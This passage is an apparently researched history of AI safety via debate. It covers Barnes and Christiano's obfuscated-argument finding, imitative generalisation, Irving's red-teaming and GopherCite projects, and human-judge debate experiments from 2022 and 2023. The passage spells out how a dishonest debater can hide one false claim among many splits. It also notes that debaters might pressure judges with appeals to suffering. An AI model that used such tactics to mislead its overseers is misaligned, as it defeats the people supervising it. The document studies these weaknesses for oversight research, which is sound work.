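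A sound argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. If an honest debater defends a true conclusion with a long argument in which every step has to hold, the dishonest debater can claim that it contains an error they can't locate. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the risk of a flaw is low enough to trust it, and another who says the risk is too high. Spot checks hardly help, because every step in the sound argument is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

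A judge who trusts long arguments that nobody has refuted will therefore accept obfuscated ones, while a judge who distrusts them will reject honest ones whenever a dishonest opponent expresses vague doubts. The judge could avoid both errors if the honest debater could show that an opponent should have found any flaw that existed. That claim is plausible for a ten-line argument. For a long one, it may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. Even a debater who knows it is true may know it from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey to a layperson in a debate.

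Irving and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that debaters with limited computing power might fail. Barnes and Christiano thought they were the first to observe that, in debates between people in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can often cause this failure, and that the result seems hard to tell from honest play. If so, a liar could use the weakness on almost any question, not just the few that are hard to compute.

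### How to hide one error among a thousand steps

Barnes and Christiano show with formal logic how this can work. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. They choose some proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true, as far as either debater can tell, and assert two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because its condition is true and its conclusion is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true.

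When the opponent challenges one of these claims, the dishonest debater splits it again. To defend any claim P, they choose a new proposition Q, also with a 50% chance of being true, and assert "if Q, then P" and "if (if Q, then P), then P". If P is true, both assertions are true. If P is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on Q, so splitting a claim never adds errors to the argument.

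After two rounds of splitting there are four claims. The dishonest debater has used B to split the first original claim and C to split the second. Each case in the table has a 25% chance.

| Is A true? | Is the other proposition true? | The only false claim of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| Yes | C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |
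| No | B is true | If B, then A |
| No | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |

Ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten of them at random finds the false one about 1% of the time. With twenty levels there are more than a million claims, and the chance falls to about one in 100,000.

The dishonest debater doesn't have to write all this out, because a debate follows a single path and ten rounds require only ten propositions and twenty claims. If the honest debater guesses at every split, the path ends at the false claim once in 1,024 debates. The strategy works only if A, B and the rest seem equally likely to be true or false to both debaters, since an honest debater who knew whether A was true would know which claim to attack. This is easy to arrange in self-play, because the opponent is a copy of the same model and is unsure about the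 same things.

The logical version is only a toy example, because its claims get longer with each split instead of easier to judge. Barnes and Christiano give a looser recipe for ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must be substantial enough that, if it is false and the judge accepts it, it helps prove the answer. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and implies the answer, and repeats the process. They end up either defending something true or having collected so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

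### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could do this for every physics question they were studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions in which the dishonest answers to the lower questions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question above them. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every question in the tree, and at the early branches they could not tell which half contained it.

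Obfuscated arguments can look like honest ones. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how anyone came to believe the conclusion, but the same can be true of an honest argument. A physicist may reach an answer by a shortcut that feels right after years of practice, and then have to justify the shortcut to the judge or lay out the whole argument without it. Like obfuscated arguments, many honest ones are also long and can fail because of a single error. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments. One had about thirty questions when it was less than half complete. The other had more than twenty when only one branch had reached a claim for the judge to decide, and Barnes and Christiano thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one of its questions.

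A longer argument also requires more certainty at each step. If thirty independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 29%. At 99% each, it is about 74%. In the largest disagreement at the end of any completed branch, the honest answer put the probability at about 100% and the dishonest one at about 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano said was probably unreasonable to expect.

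There is little evidence that people can readily build such arguments. When a commenter asked whether Barnes and her colleagues had shown theirs to other experts, Barnes said they had not done so systematically. She told Filan in April 2021 that they had made up a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them. They also found examples in free-form debates, but it was less clear how much the tactic helped there, since a dishonest debater could already evade questions and exploit ambiguity.

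### The RSA-2048 illustration

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two very large primes that nobody has published. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. It does, and fast tests can show this without finding the factors. The honest debater reports the result of such a test, then proves the test reliable by arguing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

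The dishonest debater picks a number X, chosen so that both debaters think a factor is about as likely to lie below it as above it, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these two halves is false, but not which. An honest debater who could reliably choose the false half could repeat the choice on smaller and smaller ranges and find a factor after about a thousand rounds. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one step of the honest proof must be wrong but that it is impossible to say which. If both arguments keep splitting, each debate ends with a claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The honest argument's final claim is always true, and so is the dishonest argument's unless the debate happens to land on a factor, which is rare.

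The judge could tell the arguments apart by checking enough steps. But Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power to do that, there is no need for a clever debate, because each side could write out its full proof and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through it line by line.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments are obviously different in kind. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake is therefore evidence for the proof, while failing to find factors means almost nothing. Judges could learn to reject arguments like the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano expected the physics arguments to be harder to recognise, and noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect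 proofs for years.

### What debaters with limited computation can settle

The PSPACE and NEXP results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real systems to have. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model would represent problems internally in clever ways and could explain small parts of those representations to the judge, so that a short debate could verify an argument far too long to write out. They now called this hope overly optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

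MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives a proof to Arthur, who must check it in polynomial time but may toss coins to decide what to look at. A yes-or-no question is in MA if Arthur accepts some proof at least two-thirds of the time when the answer is yes, and accepts no proof more than one-third of the time when the answer is no. MA is NP with a checker who can use randomness. The 2018 paper's scheme can reach NP without an opponent.

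Barnes told Filan that if the opponent has no idea where the flaw is, choosing branches at random would work just as well, so the second debater adds nothing. Random search can still work when the argument is small. Three thousand random debates would have about a 95% chance of finding one false claim among 1,024, but no feasible number would be likely to find one among 2¹⁰⁰. This reasoning is straightforward when every step of the argument has to hold. It is less clear when the argument offers alternatives, any of which would be enough, and Barnes said she had not managed to finish the proofs.

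Random search also works for arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes. If a conclusion fails only when at least 100 of its 1,024 supporting claims are false, ten random checks will find a false one about 64% of the time. Debate could therefore still verify arguments too long for a person to follow unaided, provided they were robust in this way or small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither robust nor small enough.

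They thought this had caused serious trouble in their debates between people. An expert is often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies this confidence and that a layperson can check step by step. The expert thinks with more advanced concepts, which keep the argument short, and may trust them because they have worked before. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the same gap can arise with AI. The version of a computation that a person can judge may be so long that the AI could never produce it, even when the version another AI can judge is quite short.

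Barnes gave the example of a model that has learned that one way of breaking down physics problems works better than another. In principle, it could claim that the method worked well on both the first and second halves of its training data, and invite its opponent to challenge either half. But the model has only the learned preference and no record of the individual cases. An honest opponent has no record of them either, so neither can tell which half of the claim is false.

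### The same difficulty in amplification

Barnes and Christiano expected obfuscated arguments to limit iterated amplification too. In that method, a model learns from answers that a person pieces together from easier sub-questions. There is no opponent to mislead anyone, but the method still depends on how the person or model divides up the question. Barnes wrote in reply to a commenter that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a division that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. For example, someone could ask whether RSA-2048 has factors by asking about the range below X and the range above it. A model that knew of no factor in either range might answer "no" twice, and the combined answer would be wrong. In general, she wrote, one can't always tell a division that leads to a wrong answer from one that leads to a right answer without unpacking the entire tree of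 questions.

This made the finding more serious for Barnes and Christiano, whose interest in debate came largely from what it could teach them about amplification.

### Replies at the time

One commenter suggested that when the dishonest debater produces an argument like this, the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument is suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion are hard to defend. A physicist may feel that a problem will get messy if approached one way and stay clean if approached another, but cannot prove it to someone who has never solved such problems. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice that an argument about forces looked odd where an argument about energy would be simpler. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and a judge in the same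 position could not see why the honest debater found an argument suspicious.

John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, proposed a different method in a comment that appears in *All of John Schulman's Comments + Replies*. Each debater would first write out a detailed argument in terms the judge could understand, and the other would read it. During the debate, both could quote short passages from each other's text. If the honest debater quoted a statement and called it unsupported, the dishonest one would have to produce the sentences that supported it. Barnes replied that this does work and was close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. The method avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring that the debaters be able to write out the whole argument, so it settles problems in MA, whereas the team had originally hoped to settle problems in PSPACE.

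Barnes and Christiano had considered a third reply, letting the judge decide which kinds of argument are easy to check. This would probably work in the RSA case. They thought it would fail where the model's concepts don't match the structure of any argument a person could follow, because the model might then really be unable to find an error in the argument. It could also fail when the model would notice any error but can't convince the judge that it would.

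In January 2021, Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* summarised the finding for his weekly newsletter on alignment research. He thought the problem looked challenging but was unsure whether it would matter in practice. He felt that the techniques researchers use to make models robust should be able to deal with it, but said he was very confused about this and wanted more work on it. Barnes asked him how those techniques might apply.

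Barnes later became somewhat more hopeful. In a comment on the 2024 post about oracles, she noted that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many small claims. This is easy with prime factors, but she thought it might often be "knowably hard", in which case researchers might be able to identify when a liar can build such an argument. Irving replied that weaker cases are common, such as any request for the best example of something, where Alice offers the best she has found so far. Bob can usually win these if he gets more computing time, so one could test an answer by checking whether it changes depending on who has more. Prime factors are different because there is nothing useful between finding no factor and finding one. Irving thought a solution would have to show that such wide gaps occur only alongside extra structure that a protocol could exploit. Theorists have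 since found protocols that handle part of the problem.

### What Barnes and Christiano decided to do

They saw two ways forward. One was to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws. The other was to stop using debate to justify what a model has learned from data, and find another reason to trust it. Christiano was exploring the second approach under the name "learning the prior", which Barnes later called imitative generalisation.

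Barnes explained the idea to Filan with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, a model may learn to call any snowy picture a husky, and then misidentify a husky on grass. With imitative generalisation, the computer would instead search for written instructions that help people label the training photographs correctly. People would also judge how plausible the instructions are before seeing any results, and they would mark down a rule about snow. They would then use the instructions to label new photographs, and a model would learn from those labels. Debaters could cite these instructions instead of a habit that nobody can justify. Barnes stressed that she and her colleagues had no practical version. One unsolved difficulty was how to write down everything a large neural network knows in a form that people can understand and a computer can still search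 efficiently.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that machine learning experiments or theoretical research would probably teach more about the problem than further experiments with people. Barnes still wanted someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and she told Filan that their case was "really not very solid". But she doubted it would be reassuring if human debaters failed to produce such arguments in an experiment, because people don't normally think this way and may be bad at it, whereas training on debates would strongly push a system to become good at it.

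## The quiet period, 2021 to 2022

Barnes was not going to run that experiment herself. When Filan asked about her work on debate in April 2021, she said she was "not actually working on debate anymore". Christiano announced a new organisation with a different agenda that month. Four posts from January to April 2021 link to Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments, and the next post to link to it dates from January 2022. Links are a crude measure of interest, but the gap is consistent with both researchers' move to other work.

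Research on debate did not stop altogether. Irving kept working towards debate at DeepMind, and in 2022 a group based mainly at New York University published two experiments with human judges.

### Where the researchers went

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and by July 2022 he was leading its scalable alignment team. In an interview that month, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan 2022), he said he had continued the work he began with Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, putting discussion-based safety methods into practice with real language models.

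Amodei left OpenAI around the turn of 2021 with colleagues who went on to found Anthropic. Commenters in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* said that Amanda Askell, Irving's co-author on the call for social scientists, had also left. They added that Jan Leike had recently joined OpenAI and would lead its alignment team.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. On 27 April 2021, he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) that he was now working full-time on the center, a new non-profit. It focused on intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want them to do. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he returned to OpenAI as a board member in September 2026.

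Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021. She told Filan she was a "miscellaneous safety strategy person" who wrote a lot of documents and ran a few small machine learning experiments. She was not sure what she would do next.

### Why they moved on

Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano had looked at obfuscated arguments until they were "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation", and then turned to other things. She gave this as the reason for stopping and did not mention money or the departures.

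She said of the earlier work that the detailed rules of debate were in some sense irrelevant. The team had changed them repeatedly to find out which problems a better rule would fix. In her view, better rules had fixed ambiguity and evasion but not obfuscated arguments. Once the team had found a problem that better rules had not fixed, it had little more to learn from changing them.

Obfuscated arguments also undercut Christiano's main reason for liking debate, because they prevent a debater from steering the exchange towards an error. In an online discussion of the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, he had written that an error deep in a large tree of sub-questions might never come up while an amplified model was training, but that a strategic debater could steer the exchange towards it. He said this had been his main argument for debate in 2015.

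Interest in amplification seems to have faded too. Barnes had told a commenter on the December 2020 post that she planned to write about how obfuscated arguments affect amplification. A later reader could not find the follow-up post and asked whether obfuscated arguments were the main reason research interest in amplification had "seemingly declined a lot" over three years, but received no reply.

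Other people still defended debate. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, posted on 29 December 2020, considered how debate might work without assuming that a person can check every step of an argument broken into smaller parts. *Why I'm excited about Debate* followed on 15 January 2021.

### What imitative generalisation was meant to add

Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge learned from patterns in data. Debate suits the first kind, and imitative generalisation was meant to cover the second, including learned habits such as preferring energy arguments to force arguments in physics.

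Debaters would not have to go back through the training data whenever such a habit came up. The method would go through the data once and produce something that people can consult afterwards. Barnes asked Filan to imagine a very long text of rules, physical constants and useful principles. A computer searches through many such texts and scores each one on two things:

- **Prior:** how plausible people find the text before they see how well it does.
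- **Likelihood:** how probable the text makes each example in the training data, as judged by people who follow it.

A text's score is its prior multiplied by all the likelihoods, and the search keeps the text with the highest score. In the dog photograph example, suppose that a rule about snow and a rule about fur and pointed ears both pick out every husky in the training set. Their likelihoods are equal, so if people consider the snow rule a thousand times less plausible, its score is a thousandth of the other rule's.

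A text holding everything a large model knows would be too long for anyone to read, so Barnes proposed using debate to produce the scores. One debater might point to an unreasonable passage and argue that it should lower the prior. Later debates could end in a step of reasoning or in a statement in the text, such as when to use energy arguments.

The method was also a response to a worry about ordinary training. A model that does well on training data may be describing the world honestly, or it may be predicting what its trainers will mark as correct. Where the trainers have made mistakes, a model of the second kind scores higher, and nobody can be sure how it will behave on questions that people cannot check. Imitative generalisation would rely on people's judgement of what is plausible instead of on what a neural network finds easy to learn.

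Barnes saw a further difficulty in a text that is only an instruction to copy the output of some large neural network. Such a text would fit the data very well but explain nothing. One possible way to write down what such a network knows was to search for a neural network together with notes on what its parts do. If a note described a part as distinguishing pointed ears from floppy ones when it really distinguished boats from aeroplanes, people who relied on it would label the dogs wrongly, and the search would reject the note. This brought the project close to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and Barnes told listeners she would be glad to see many more people work on it.

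### Whether a model will say what it knows

Debate assumes that the debaters are playing the game, but a system might ignore the game and deceive its supervisors about what it is doing. Christiano's later work on eliciting latent knowledge starts from this more basic problem.

Irving told Filan that he expected a full solution to need both projects. Research on eliciting latent knowledge concerned whether a model could be made to report its reasons at all. In his own work, Irving assumed that this was roughly possible and studied how a person could check reasons too complicated to read. If someone solved only the first problem, a model that reached a conclusion by analysing 100 terabytes of data would not deceive people about simple things, but it could not explain that conclusion to them in any reasonable time. Something like debate would have to pick out the part of the analysis that a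 person most needed to see.

### What Barnes expected of debate in 2021

Barnes told Filan that obfuscated arguments made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". She thought imitative generalisation, combined with debate or amplification, might cover all the ways a model can know something, but she was not confident.

She was less troubled by the usual first objection, that debaters will learn to sway judges with rhetoric. She had once thought debate unpromising herself because political debate is so dismal. But she said that people had not tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth, and that AI debates allow rules that human debates do not, such as questioning a saved copy of a debater. Designers could also forbid certain kinds of rhetoric, have monitors watch for suspicious tactics, or stop training before the debaters found the most persuasive arguments possible.

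She worried more that debaters might persuade judges to ignore their instructions, because the experiments had assumed judges would follow them. For example, a debater might tell a judge that they would suffer horribly if they chose the other side. She saw a milder version in American policy debate, where a team may argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for it regardless of the facts. A rule against such appeals would not fully solve the problem, because some questions people want answered are about what they ought to do.

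Barnes did not think research would ever give strong assurance that debate was safe. She expected the argument for it to be closer to "we can't do any better". That argument had first drawn her to debate. She could not see what other method of human supervision would succeed if people did not favour the truth even slightly when two evenly matched debaters argued.

### What Irving was building

In July 2022, Filan began by asking Irving what had happened to AI safety via debate. Irving replied, "I'm still doing that stuff." He had broadened the idea into a search for any protocol in which people and machines discuss a problem and reach answers that people still endorse after reflection. This would include debate with quoted evidence or with more aggressive attempts to find flaws.

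Irving had also changed his mind about the judge, who in the 2018 design stays silent until the end. He now thought this was obviously wrong, because people need to ask questions and say what they have understood so far. He expected debaters to learn to encourage this without a special rule. A debater who thinks she is winning has a reason to check with the judge during the debate, because she may discover a misunderstanding while she still has time to correct it. Filan objected that a debater who learns more about the judge can manipulate the judge better. Irving answered that he would not feel safe if a malicious debater were harmless only because it understood the judge poorly.

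*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* was one of two projects Irving worked on at DeepMind that tested parts of the debate design. One model wrote on the order of a million questions meant to make a second model misbehave. The second model answered them, and a classifier picked out the answers that looked harmful or false, so that people had far fewer to check. The team also trained the first model by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward, while the second model stayed fixed. Irving called this a first, very primitive example of the self-play in debate.

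The other project was GopherCite, a system that searches the web to answer a question and adds a verbatim quotation from the page it found. Human raters check whether the quotation supports the answer. Every debate has to end in something the judge can verify. Few facts are already known to every judge, and quotations give judges more that they can verify.

Raters found the answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. On a selection of questions asking for simple explanations, the figure was 67%, and it rose to 80% when the system declined to answer the third it was least sure of. An answer can be plausible and supported and still be false. Irving thought this was rare but had no estimate of how often. Filan pointed out that the system first chose an answer and then looked for the evidence that sounded best. Irving replied that one quotation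 was never supposed to be enough, and that the plan was to let an opponent answer with its own quotations.

He had not yet built the whole system or run long debates with many rounds, and he said that most questions about what would work remained open. He called Barnes and Christiano's finding a potential obstacle that they did not know how to get past, but he did not treat it as a reason to stop. He was fairly confident that future models would criticise themselves, but less confident about what form this would take.

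Irving also accepted the objection that this whole line of work may speed up the arrival of dangerous AI systems, because a method that gets good results from weak human feedback makes systems more capable as well as easier to supervise. He said he had chosen to make this trade-off because he did not think that getting models to explain themselves honestly would be enough without a way to check the explanations.

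### One argument for each side

Experiments with people continued at New York University. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. The task resembled the hidden-passage task, except that the judges could briefly open the story.

The researchers took multiple-choice questions and kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, which had either fooled most hurried readers or been judged the best decoy by most people who had read the whole story. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one answer to each question, using up to 500 characters and one to three short quotations. Writers earned $0.10 each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong one they had defended, because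 wrong answers are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 crowd workers who had passed a reading test. Three people judged each question, and each had 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, grouped by how the researchers picked the wrong option.

| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
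|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers (about half the questions) | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Only readers in a hurry | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Only readers of the whole story | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Quotations helped in each row of the reading task, and the written arguments did not add to the gain. The writers had chosen those quotations to win, so the result resembles that of the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge also gained from evidence picked by two opponents.

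Judges also tended to choose the longer argument. Every ten extra words made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick that side, whether it was right or wrong. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the result arose because the arguments were too independent of each other. Each writer made a case without seeing the other side's, so nobody pointed out flaws in the opposing argument. The researchers did not think the time limit explained the result, since limits of 60 to 120 seconds had made almost no difference in a pilot.

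### Adding a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a second round in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers read the existing arguments and wrote a counter-argument to one side of each question. Bonuses were again higher for defending wrong answers.

The researchers hired 32 judges, tried them out in a pilot and kept the better 16. These judges had five minutes for each judgement. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the replies, by moving a slider whose middle position meant that they abstained. At first the payments made it worth answering if a judge was at least 60% sure. Many judges were overconfident, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75%. This is how the final judgements came out:

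| Worth answering if at least | Help beyond the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| 60% sure | quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| 75% sure | quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| 75% sure | quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

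None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. At the lower threshold, the arguments seemed to do slight harm and made judges confidently wrong more often. At the higher threshold, they made no difference to the accuracy of the answers judges gave. The replies did not help either. At the lower threshold, judges with arguments were correct 72.8% of the time before the replies and 72.2% after.

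Weak writing was probably not the cause. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments on a ten-point scale, and the averages ranged from 7.1 for replies defending wrong answers to 7.9 for replies defending correct ones. Between 85% and 90% of the replies clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer. Some questions may have been unsuitable. When a question had a plain factual answer, the writer defending the wrong one was at a strong disadvantage. When it asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers could be partly right and the two sides looked about equally convincing.

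The two studies are good evidence that one or two rounds of short written argument add little for a reader who already has the quotations and some time with the text. They are much weaker evidence about the design that OpenAI had tested, because the writers did not debate live, the judges could not ask them questions, and nothing narrowed the dispute to a single point. Parrish and colleagues left open whether debate might work better on highly technical questions.

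### Helping people judge without an opponent

OpenAI kept one part of debate, the criticism of a model's answers. In June 2022 William Saunders, Jan Leike and colleagues published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, about models that point out flaws in their own output to help people evaluate it. Saunders and his co-author Long Ouyang had worked on OpenAI's debates. In the 2018 scheme, a model's answer followed by a criticism is a debate of two statements. Irving thought of debate in its most general sense as models that criticise themselves.

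Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote both reading studies, led another experiment that year. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get correct answers with the model's help, and the experts' answers show whether they succeeded. Bowman's participants chatted with a language model, and no second model argued against it. They then answered exam-style questions from MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, and questions about long stories that they had five minutes to look through. People with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

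Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and offered a less encouraging explanation. In the 399 MMLU conversations with the model, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.52 messages, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.60. Accuracy was highest when people had not talked to the model. The pattern also appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, though not for the questions about stories.

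The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer for the rest. This can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any real supervision. Suppose a person knows 40 answers out of 100 and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Keeping those 40 and copying the model on the other 60 gives 82 correct answers, even if the person never notices a mistake by the model. If the questions are too hard for the person to know any answers, the score falls to the model's 70. The message counts do not prove that participants did this, since harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

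Recchia and colleagues also ran a small test of one-turn debate, in which 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions and could chat with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Half also read arguments the model had written for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

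In the main experiment, 106 freelancers could research GPT-4's answers online, and half of them also received questions from the model to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers warn that their results apply only to simple methods and provide little evidence about debates with several rounds.

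Bowman kept working on debate after the two reading studies. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, an undated talk, he said that his work on supervision focused mainly on debate between AI systems with a person as moderator. He credited a collaborator at Anthropic with turning the idea into a coherent plan, and traced it to the 2018 paper and to later work by Irving, Askell and Barnes.

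## Human judges again, from New York University in 2023 to 2026

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said he wanted a way to get correct answers from language models on factual questions that no person could otherwise answer. In the two reading experiments of 2022, one or two rounds of written argument had not helped readers who could look at the story themselves. Bowman then joined Michael and colleagues in a new experiment on the same kind of question. This time the judge never saw the story, and the debate lasted as long as the judge wanted. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues called this the first demonstration that debate helps judges find the truth on a realistic task.

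### A judge who never sees the story

The questions came from QuALITY, the dataset of questions about long texts that the 2022 experiments had also used. The researchers kept only hard questions, which most readers with 45 seconds to look at the story got wrong and every reader with unlimited time got right. The readers with unlimited time also had to have said that the answer depended on more than a sentence or two. The stories were science fiction, so judges had no basis for choosing an answer at the start, and in 91% of debates their opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.

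Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a Master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

1. The judge reads the question and two answers, and says how likely each answer is.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
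3. From then on they take turns. Each turn has up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation from the story, which the website marks as verbatim.
4. Between rounds the judge gives a new estimate, which the debaters can see, and may question them or tell them what still needs an answer.
5. The judge either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.

The website showed the judge the speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who was lying.

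A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gives the right answer 50% scores −1. One who gives it 80% scores about −0.32, so another round raises the score only if it lifts that probability above about 83%. Debaters scored according to the probability the judge gave their side at the end. The researchers ranked everyone on leaderboards but paid judges by the hour.

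Advisers in the consultancies had twice the character limit that debaters had. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judges correct | Average rounds | Average judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
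| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%. Debates between people were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. The average debate revealed 3.5% of the story.

The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracies. In every format except debate between people, the average judge would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. Judges lost points for extra rounds, and logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Judges were overconfident at the high end of the scale in all four formats. Even in debates between people, they were right only 88% of the time when they said they were at least 95% sure.

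The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy in June, four months after the debates began, and the mix of players changed over those months. The significance test also assumes that sessions are independent, although the same few people judged many of them and several questions came from the same story. Michael and colleagues reran the analysis with partial controls for these problems and maintained their conclusion.

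### Where judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every session in which people argued and the judge chose wrongly, about 25 in each format. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get a decisive piece of evidence from a dishonest adviser. Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time.

In debates, where an opponent can produce the missing evidence, judges made other kinds of mistakes. In 46% of the mistaken judgments, the honest debater had overlooked something useful in the story, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A third of the mistakes came from stopping too soon, either after a single round or right after the judge changed sides, before anyone could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round would prevent most of those. The researchers also expected better debaters to overlook fewer passages, but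 acknowledged that the dishonest side would improve too.

The 2018 proposal called for judges to vote against anyone caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest people can misread a story, and asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still turned sharply against obvious liars, but at least one debater arguing for the correct answer decided that a deliberate lie was the best way to win.

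### What had changed since 2022

Michael and colleagues offered several reasons why they got a positive result when the 2022 experiments had not. Their debaters always faced the possibility of another round, which gave them more reason to avoid false claims than the 2022 writers, who never had to defend a claim for more than one reply. Their judges could also ask questions. In 2022 the judge could skim the story, which may have taught them more than the arguments did.

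The 2022 experiments had also compared the arguments with quotations alone, and the 2023 experiment had no such condition. The amount of evidence doesn't explain the gain from debate, since consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did and their judges did worse. But a consultant's quotations all come from one side, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from the arguments or from having two opponents choose the passages.

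Obfuscated arguments caused no significant trouble in the New York debates, but this is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Barnes and Christiano had chosen tricky physics questions to find the limits of debate, while a question that a few quotations can settle leaves a liar little room to build a long argument. The New York debates also had no recursive structure. Debaters wrote freely, and judges who felt lost could report a probability near 50%. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues have since studied the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

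### GPT-4 as a debater

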